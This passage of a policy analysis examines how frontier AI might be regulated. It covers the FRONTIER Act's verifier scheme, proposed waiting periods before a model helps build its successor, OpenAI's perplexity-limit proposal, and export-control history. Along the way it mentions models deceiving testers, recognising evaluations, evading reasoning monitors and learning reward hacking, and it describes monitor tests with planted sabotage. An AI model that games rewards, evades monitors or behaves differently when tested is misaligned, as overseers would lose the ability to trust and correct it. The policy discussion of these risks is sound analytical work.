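| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier, who reports at least every six months |

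The revenue and spending figures are totals for the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A company can work out its tier from its accounts and training records. The main sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, promised developers "clear rules of the road", and a co-sponsor said the bill would spare smaller innovators from red tape, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The tiers mostly support that promise. But a company has to meet both the revenue and the spending conditions, so a well-funded laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier, as it would under the state laws.

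The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. Raising them would help if ordinary models crossed 10^26 operations. If developers could build a dangerous capability with far less computing, an Under Secretary with excellent technical advice would see the problem, but only Congress could extend the act to those models.

The bill's definition of a serious incident is better than California's. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control would both be reportable even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have qualified.

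### What the verifiers would have to judge

An auditor would check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework, much as in Illinois. A licensed verifier would have the harder job of deciding whether a very large developer's safeguards were good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if they make a model's anticipated benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of both.

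This is about as far from a bright line as a legal test can be. One natural reading is that the expected benefit B must exceed the expected loss from a catastrophe, which is its probability p multiplied by its cost L:

p < B / L

Suppose a model will bring $50 billion of benefits and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. The test then permits any probability below 1%. If the developer persuades the verifier that the benefits will be $100 billion, the limit rises to 2%. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched used a target of less than one in ten million per year. An honest, careful verifier could still approve a risk that most people would find shocking, because the test allows more risk when the developer forecasts larger benefits.

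The government would still need experts if it relied on private verifiers. Before licensing a verifier, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach the acceptable level. An official who can't judge a safety case will struggle to judge a verifier's method for doing so. The Under Secretary must also issue the licensing rules, the minimum requirements for frameworks and the criteria for significant changes to models and frameworks. The deadline for all three, including public consultation, is 180 days, whereas Britain took most of a decade to write its first offshore safety rules.

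The duties that carry fines in the FRONTIER Act's verification section are mostly bright lines. A developer would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day if it failed to hire a verifier, denied the verifier access or missed a report. The section sets no fine for leaving a risk poorly controlled, although the Under Secretary could specify by regulation when a developer must correct a problem.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary renewed it on fresh findings. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer requested one, and no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds. This would be a great improvement on the informal restrictions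 of June 2026. Oddly, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment only if the department had already published methods that bear on the finding, so the department would have less to prove if it had published none.

### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Each developer would choose its own auditor and verifier. The bill's independence rules for auditors match those in Illinois. Verifiers would have to show they are independent of the AI industry, under conflict-of-interest rules that the Under Secretary would write. Verifiers would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which would make it harder for a developer to negotiate a gentler version first. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings.

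These are sensible protections, but a verifier would still want its contract renewed. Because there are only a few very large developers, losing one client could cost it a third of its income. Card-security assessors depend less on any one client because they have many merchants to work for.

Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules won't work and that competing verifiers, "accountable for real-world outcomes", would keep up with the science. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. That threat would be a strong incentive in a field with frequent accidents, but catastrophes are so rare that a careless verifier might work for decades without one, and revoking its licence afterwards would be too late to prevent the harm.

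The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and could claim only for death or serious physical injury. A verifier that followed its obligations and the government's rules would not be liable. Without this protection, few firms would enter the market, because none could insure itself against a trillion-dollar claim. But the protection leaves the licence as the main thing a verifier has to lose, so the quality of its work depends heavily on the official who supervises it.

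The government could weaken the link between verifier and developer by collecting a fee from each developer and assigning it a new verifier every few years. Khan also suggests rotating auditors and selecting them independently, and raises the possibility of government staff doing the assessments. Because there are roughly five frontier developers to assess, Khan thinks a government team might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent.

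### Methods and assessors that do not exist yet

Khan's paper comments on a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June 2026, before Congress had the FRONTIER Act, but much of the paper applies to the bill. OpenAI proposed that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

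Khan objects that the blueprint depends on measures and auditors that don't yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and no real pool of firms qualified to audit frontier developers. The deadline makes this worse, because developers would escape evaluation when CAISI was busiest. Khan would prefer extending the deadline by a limited amount over granting permission automatically.

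The lack of testing methods is a problem for both rules and safety cases. Without a test for loss of control, a legislature can't set a pass mark and a verifier must rely on the developer's argument. But many useful rules, such as controls on copying a model's weights and deadlines for reporting incidents, need no new science.

The FRONTIER Act partly allows for the shortage of assessors. The duty to hire a verifier begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first verifier able to take on a client, so it would never begin if no firm qualified. If the licensing rules took the full 180 days and the first licence followed immediately, the duty could begin about 18 months after the act passed, and the first report could arrive six months later.

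Khan warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal system works. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois acts as targets. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a framework under the federal law. If Congress displaced California's act on the day of enactment, developers could spend that year with no legal duty to follow any framework. Congress could prevent this by leaving each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

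### Support for the bill and its rivals

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that Republican Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. That draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years and set its main tier at $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The head of ARI called blocking state laws a "generational mistake". The draft would also have established CAISI by statute, according to Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, and it covered workforce training and AI literacy, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

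The narrower version won over some critics. In a statement collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date but still wanted changes. OpenAI supports parts of it, including the independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that the company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. Groups that promote verification and companies that would choose their verifiers both have an interest in the scheme, so their support doesn't show that it would work.

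Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor the bill. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending there. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Testers without powers, and enforcers without testers

Some governments have separated technical skill from legal power. CAISI has tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, and the UK AI Security Institute does research but does not regulate. The American state offices have legal powers but less expertise. Their current staff can check deadlines and filings, but the offices would need to borrow people from a body like CAISI to judge whether a developer's tests were adequate.

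Khan thinks CAISI would struggle most to compete with industry pay, even with the roughly $100 million a year that the June draft implied. Faster hiring procedures would not close the pay gap. CAISI would also need staff cleared to use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Access to that information is one advantage a government tester has over a private verifier.

Most people with the right experience work, or used to work, for the developers. Khan therefore wants limits on officials handling a former employer's case and waiting periods before they return to industry. Both would protect the public but shrink an already small pool of recruits. An official who drafts rules can favour a former employer only in a public text that rivals can read, while one who reviews a developer's case can do it in a single confidential assessment.

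### When wide discretion is justified

*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, by the legal scholar Wills, offers the strongest defence of discretion. Supervision here means giving officials the power to demand information and wide freedom to decide what to do with it, as bank supervisors have. Wills thinks governments should use it only when no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, supervision can achieve it, and the goal matters more than the risks of giving officials so much discretion. Wills concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

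The second condition is easy to accept when the goal is to prevent mass deaths. The first is true of some dangers but not all. Nobody can yet write a good rule for detecting a model that deceives its testers, so an informed official with room for judgement may be the best option. But an official doesn't need wide discretion to check whether a company let one person copy a model's weights. Wills's own test, applied to each requirement separately, would justify supervision for detecting deception and a bright-line rule for copying weights.

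The third condition depends on staff. A supervisor who can demand any document but has no time to read it will end up trusting the developer's summary. Fixed rules that an ordinary auditor can check give the few experts more time for the questions that need them, so a regulator has more reason to adopt such rules when it is short of skilled people.

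## Waiting periods and capability limits proposed in 2026

In 2026, developers proposed several numerical requirements, including a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor and a limit on model capability. But a precise number helps outsiders only if they can observe what it measures.

### Anthropic's June framework

The framework that Anthropic published in June would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz. A covered developer would have to test its models, publish summaries of the results, have a qualified independent evaluator review them, and protect its model weights. The government could block or delay a release that posed a catastrophic risk. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

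Meeting either the revenue or the spending condition is enough, so unlike the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the framework would impose its full duties on a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

The compute threshold is harder for outsiders to check. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and often far less. The Chinese technology site 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that some of these models advanced the frontier. If McCandlish counted every stage of training that California counts, SB 53 did not require a transparency report for most of that year's Claude models. Outsiders had generally overestimated the training compute and could not have known which models were exempt.

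Anthropic's lower threshold would cover more of them. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every nine months, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for

9 × log₂(10) ≈ 30 months

of progress. The current rate may well be faster. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one training run.

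The framework's publication duties are easier to check because anyone can see whether a summary is online and whether it names an evaluator. A regulator could define "qualified" by publishing a list of evaluators. Blocking a release would still require officials to judge the risk.

### Government access before release

President Trump's executive order in June called only for voluntary government access to models before release. Congress could turn this into a bright-line rule by requiring a fixed period of access, such as 45 days. The government would know when its access began, and the release date would be public, so a violation would be easy to prove.

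The drafters would have to define what counts as giving testers access and what counts as a release. Otherwise, a developer might give testers only a chat window, or call a launch to a thousand selected customers a "preview". The drafters would also need to plan for the workload. If developers release 24 models a year and each model spends 45 days with the government, officials will have about three models to test at once, on average. Unless the law also lets the government block a release, the developer can release the model on day 46 whatever the testers found.

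Leading developers have also accepted the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. In a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices. As he describes it, the accord sets no minimum and no deadline, so an outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken it.

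### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

Anthropic's June framework named AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. The fear is that AI models will help build better models, which will then build better ones, until people can no longer keep up, a process called recursive self-improvement. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei wants to slow development but considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

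Under the proposed speed limit, a developer would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for its own AI research, according to Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, said the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic's pledge, quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and forbids its use in "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

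| Part of the pledge | Bright line or judgement | What an inspector would need |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Bright line | A calendar |
| After training | Bright line once defined | A rule for when training ends |
| Advances the frontier | Judgement | An agreed test, a margin and a model to compare with |
| Applying the model | Bright line once defined | Complete logs of internal use |
| Research aimed at improving capabilities | Judgement | A way to separate it from safety research and routine work |

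Training has no single obvious end. Suppose a developer finishes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, on 1 March and finishes reinforcement learning on 15 April. A 60-day wait would end on 30 April or 14 June, depending on which stage counts. A 14-day wait that began on 1 March would end a month before the finished model existed. If the wait began on 15 April, the developer could use partly trained versions for research before then, so a law would have to cover those too.

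The law would also have to specify how much stronger a model must be before the wait applies. Anthropic scores models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. Its unreleased models from August, September and November scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3. If the wait applied to any model at least five points above the one before, it would have covered the September model but not the November one. A developer could also gain 20 points in five steps of four points without waiting. Drafters could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that went through a wait.

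"Research aimed at improving the capabilities" of AI is the vaguest part, because a model that fixes a bug in shared software may be helping both safety and capability researchers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development AI itself performs. That could reveal a large change but probably not a single breach. A regulator could restrict the new model's access rather than the purpose of its work, barring it for 60 days from reading or changing the code, data or machines used to train other models. An inspector could check this from logs. The restriction would block some useful safety work, so the developer would need a list of exempt projects, agreed in advance.

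The public couldn't check any of this, because it can't see when training ends or read the logs. Amodei proposes embedding independent evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with some. These evaluators could confirm that a wait took place. Unless they had seen the original schedule, they would have more trouble confirming that Anthropic kept its other November promise, to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

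### How much time a wait would buy

Gould and Bostock used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of a waiting period. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers can keep using the previous AI system, which is only slightly worse.

Amodei had hoped that pacing would buy an extra year or two. In these results, the shorter wait gains about 2.6 days of delay for each day of waiting and the longer one 2.1. If the return keeps falling, a delay of one year would take a wait of more than

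365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days

Any such forecast is very uncertain, but it makes 14 days look more like a trial of the procedure than a protection. Häggström, who thinks development should stop, found the offer almost indescribably inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the wider plan a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

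A waiting period can therefore be easy to enforce and still be far too short. Legislators could lengthen it later without changing how inspectors check it, which is a good reason to get the definitions right even if the first period is short.

### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want developers to agree on limits to capability itself, which the company's chief scientist proposed on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

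Suppose a model reads a text of N tokens and, before each one, gives a probability to every possible next token. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

L is called the loss, or log-perplexity. For a text of four tokens to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4,

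L = −(1/4) × ln(0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4) = −(1/4) × ln 0.04 ≈ 0.80

perplexity = e^0.80 ≈ 2.2

The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's losses as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, a fall from 0.99 to 0.69 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rises from 37% to 50%.

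A limit on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on training compute. Perplexity falls whether a developer buys more chips or finds a better way to pretrain, so more efficient training does not make a perplexity limit obsolete the way it does a compute threshold. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning, while they still have time to stop.

Pachocki proposed that developers should not cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". One example was a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The limit would be a number, but someone would have to judge whether developers had reached the milestone. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki did not say who would judge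 this. Developers could make the milestone easier to check by choosing a test, such as whether a monitor catches 99% of planted acts of sabotage. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, but their essay did not name an outside verifier either.

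### One number on two scales

OpenAI measures loss on its own private code, according to The Rupture Brief, and Anthropic also uses its own. By Anthropic's measurements, loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. A common minimum loss of 0.70, applied to each company's own figures, would have banned the first Claude and allowed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761.

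Part of the gap comes from how each company splits text into tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. For example, two models might each give a word a probability of 0.25. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is −ln 0.25 ≈ 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5, its loss per token is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69, half as much, even though it predicts the word equally well.

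An auditor could correct for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and by testing every company's models on the same texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble these texts fairly easily. The texts would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them, and the auditor would need access to unreleased models.

### Kaplan's reply

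In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness but saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit. One is that it does not measure anything a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
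|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had losses of about 0.279 but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". Before Kaplan replied, Mowshowitz had noticed the same problem in OpenAI's models, whose loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

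In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the best models' overall capability. If the same held for the leading developers, a cap would at most halve their rate of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over, particularly if a cap led developers to put more effort into the later stages of training.

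Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make loss look worse than it is. A company could, for instance, change how it winds down pretraining without weakening the finished product. A worse loss figure would not hurt sales, whereas a company that lowers its capability score has to sell a worse product or lie. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to the first Z in the test, so its perplexity is infinite even though the model may be very capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because it is at least a concrete measurement.

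The third objection is that a cap on pretraining could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high scores dishonestly. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, those with stronger pretrained bases showed less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. Stronger pretraining also carries a risk, as OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

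The first two objections rule out perplexity as the only limit. The third is more speculative, and neither company has published evidence that settles it. Larsen and colleagues would accept the limit as one part of a wider scheme with an outside adjudicator. They warn that developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in force and could use them all at once when it ended.

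Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These additions would detect more of the danger, but the capability score depends on how testers run the model. Kaplan's comparison, for example, tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions. A law that used such a score would have to specify the configuration, because otherwise two honest testers could reach different verdicts.

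### Whom a developer's rule favours

Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. Critics worry that a leading developer will shape the rules to suit itself.

Some of Anthropic's proposals are hard to explain as self-interest. Its 10^25 threshold would cover Claude models that fall below the 10^26 threshold in state law, while start-ups below the revenue and spending minimums would be exempt. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that states should mostly remain free to go further than federal law and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits, which is the opposite of what a company seeking legal protection would normally want.

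Companies that only just meet those conditions would have more reason to complain, since outside testing would cost a larger share of their revenue than of Anthropic's. The 14-day wait does not seem to have worried investors either. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, though a single day's price is weak evidence.

The waiting period could help or hurt the leading company, depending on what triggers it. If every developer must wait after improving on its own best model, all of them slow down and the leader keeps its lead. The leader loses ground if the wait applies only to a model that beats the whole industry, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. But a developer can't tell whether it has beaten the whole industry when its rivals keep their strongest models secret. Anthropic, for example, had no capability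 score for OpenAI's unreleased November model. An inspector can therefore check only the first version of the rule, which favors the leader.

It is harder to tell who would gain from a perplexity limit. A cap would hold back whichever company is best at pretraining, and outsiders can't tell which one that is because the companies' losses are measured on different scales. However, each company proposed a measure that it already used privately.

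A company's lobbying may also differ from its published proposals. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode welcomed OpenAI's ideas on audits and incident reporting, but pointed to OpenAI executives' links with Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for industry-friendly policies and whose major donors include Brockman.

The exchange over perplexity supports Wagner's suggestion that regulators should set dominant companies against one another. Within two weeks of OpenAI's proposal, its closest rival published data showing where the limit would fail. Legislators can't expect the same scrutiny when the companies agree. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, so neither has much reason to ask who should choose those evaluators.

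## Which fixed requirements last and which date quickly

Few rules draw scrutiny as quickly as OpenAI's perplexity limit did, and a bad rule can stay in force for years. The best record of how a technical limit ages comes from American export controls on supercomputers, which officials revised repeatedly between 1991 and 2006.

### Eight limits in fifteen years

The United States required a licence to export powerful computers to certain countries, because a buyer might use one to design missiles or nuclear weapons. Officials defined "powerful" by speed, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table draws on *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, and on official notices published with a White House announcement (White House, 2006). From 1996 onward, the figures are for civilian buyers in countries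 such as China and Russia.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | Time until the next change |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 or 1992 | 195 | About 2 to 3 years |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1 to 2 years |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 3 years 6 months |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 7 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 6 months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 5 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 1 year |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 4 years 1 month |

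The eight limits lasted a little under two years on average, and four lasted a year or less. The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about eleven years, doubling about every 13 months. By 2004, the 1996 limit would have covered many new desktop computers.

Some limits lasted longer because officials left more room above the machines already on sale. If ordinary computers double in speed every T months, and the limit is h times their present speed, they reach it after

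T × log₂(h) months

In August 2000 officials expected a machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so they set the limit at 28,000. If speeds doubled every 13 months, widely available machines would pass that limit about six weeks after the expected machine arrived. To last three years, the limit would have had to be nearly seven times that machine's speed. But a higher limit also exempts more machines with military uses. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), 47 known military applications ran on computers between the old limit of 20,000 and the new one of 28,000, and buyers no longer needed a licence for those machines.

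Congress made the system slower. A defence act passed in November 1997 required exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a country of concern. The President could raise that figure, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report, a delay that Congress later cut to 60 days. In August 2000 President Clinton reported a rise to 28,000, and it took effect on 26 February 2001. By then the government had raised the licence limit to 85,000, and the notification figure rose to match it on 20 March, after only 22 days at 28,000.

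### When the measure itself failed

The largest problem was that the controls applied to individual machines, but buyers could link many cheaper ones into a cluster. Raising the limit could not fix this. GAO found that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit, and called the controls "ineffective". However, experts at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build, so the controls may still have slowed some buyers.

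MTOPS was also a poor measure of a single machine. It depended heavily on the processor's clock rate and ignored factors such as how quickly memory supplied data, so two computers that performed equally well could fall on different sides of the limit. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, agreed on a new formula called Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), which administers the American controls, adopted it in April 2006 and set the new limit at 0.75 "weighted teraflops". The government said the formula was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order supercomputers from commercial systems. Critics had objected that a change to teraflops would merely replace one measure of speed with another.

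The measure therefore lasted longer than a typical number. Winter and Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI judge in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* that MTOPS was not significantly related to the controls' purpose for nearly seven years before it was replaced. On that view the measure worked for about eight years, while a typical number lasted two. A harsher estimate is four years, because a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments had already found MTOPS a poor benchmark by the end of 1995.

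The AI threshold of 10^26 FLOP has stood since October 2023, longer than most of the export limits. It was initially set somewhat above the compute used to train the models of the day. Regularly raising or lowering it would keep it useful only while training compute remains a reasonable guide to what a model can do, and compute is already a less reliable guide than it was.

### Governance misspecification

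Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule that fails to achieve its purpose because it relies on a bad proxy. They borrow the idea from AI research. In 2016 OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. It learned to drive in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and never finished. A law's purpose corresponds to winning the race, its text to the points, and its effect in practice to the boat's behaviour.

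Every proxy is somewhat over- or under-inclusive, but a rule that uses one can still be worth having, as speed limits are. A rule is misspecified when the mismatch is bad enough to defeat the rule's purpose.

The wording of a fixed requirement can fail to match its purpose from the first day. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars defined them so broadly that it covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. In other cases, someone finds a way around the wording. A 1967 treaty banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed missiles that would leave orbit before completing a full circle.

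Strictly speaking, a requirement becomes obsolete when the technology moves away from a proxy that once worked or seemed likely to work. A 1992 US law required makers of digital recorders to pay royalties on home copying. Congress expected people to use digital tape and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court later held that the law did not cover an early MP3 player.

Some of the worst failures of bright-line rules were not caused by the rules going out of date. The Class 0 rating failed at Grenfell Tower even though a government test had exposed the danger in 2001. In its first year, California's definition of an incident did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Better drafting would have helped from the start in both cases, while frequent updating would have helped only if officials had been willing to act on what they knew.

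Winter and Bullock recommend avoiding proxies where possible. Their example is the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, which bans any contract or combination in restraint of trade. It has lasted longer than every technical limit discussed here, but courts have had to work out much of its meaning case by case.

### Six kinds of requirement, from most to least durable

A fixed requirement lasts longest when it depends on few technical facts staying true. The table ranks requirements for frontier developers on that basis.

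| Requirement | Why it lasts or dates | What would make it obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting, keeping records, protecting whistleblowers and admitting inspectors | It concerns companies and people, whatever the design of the model | AI agents do most of the work, so few employees see what goes wrong |
| 2. Basic security controls | Weak logins and careless insiders are old problems | A new kind of attack, or AI agents that share employees' permissions |
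| 3. Waiting periods | Anyone can count days, but the progress a developer makes per day can change | Training that never clearly ends, or much faster AI research |
| 4. Compute thresholds | Compute stays measurable while its link to capability weakens | Better training methods, distillation, or groups of small models working together |
| 5. Named evaluations and pass marks | A test reflects the dangers known when someone wrote it | Models that all pass, have learned the questions, or recognise the test |
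| 6. Prescribed training or safeguard techniques | Researchers are still replacing the techniques | A better method that the rule does not allow |

The evidence that fixed requirements can last is strongest for security. The US Defense Department has held contractors to 110 security requirements since 2016, and Cyber Essentials has relied on a few basic controls for more than ten years. The wording still matters, because a rule that requires encryption will outlast one that names a particular algorithm.

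For the last row, Schuett and colleagues give a good example of a rule that would have become outdated, a requirement that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Developers had relied on this method for years to make models refuse harmful requests, but by 2024 new research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. The rule would have forced developers to keep using the older method even if the new one made it unnecessary.

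Waiting periods are the hardest to rank because no government has enforced one for AI. If AI doubled the speed of research, a 60-day wait would still be easy to check, but the developer's older models could do twice as much research in that time, so the rule would lose value even if everyone followed it. Named evaluations rank lower because developers can train for a test, as they can for China's pass marks.

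A durable duty can also date quickly if the threshold that triggers it does. The 1997 act required officials to check how buyers in countries of concern were using exported computers. In January 2002 about 700 inspections were outstanding, some for computers no longer advanced enough to need controls. The state AI laws have the opposite problem. Their reporting duties could last for decades, but they apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less.

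The ranking measures how long a requirement lasts, not how much it protects people. Incident reports are at the top partly because they require so little. Officials receive them after an attack has begun, whereas a named evaluation might have kept the model off the market.

### How Schuett and colleagues rated nine practices

In 2024, Schuett and colleagues asked the related question of how specific a legal requirement should be for each of the nine practices in the British government's paper. They called their method coarse and were unsure of the exact answer for many of the practices.

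| Practice | How specific | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that match safeguards to a model's abilities | Abstract | Experts disagree about which safeguards are enough |
| Evaluations and attacks by testers | Abstract | Testing is still more art than science |
| Reporting information | Quite specific | Officials know roughly what to ask for |
| Security controls | In the middle | Much depends on how a company implements them |
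| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Specific for ordinary software, less so for AI | Software companies have settled customs, but flaws in a model can be hard to fix |
| Labels and watermarks for AI-generated material | Fairly specific | Standards from other fields already exist |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract | Researchers disagree about priorities |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | The best techniques keep changing |
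| Checking training data | Quite abstract | The risks are not well understood |

The two lists are largely similar, with reporting near the top of both and tests and safeguard techniques near the bottom. They differ on security because Schuett and colleagues rated security as a whole, including attacks specific to AI, while the second row above covers only basic controls. A legislature could set fixed requirements for basic controls now and leave defences against new attacks to a goal-based duty.

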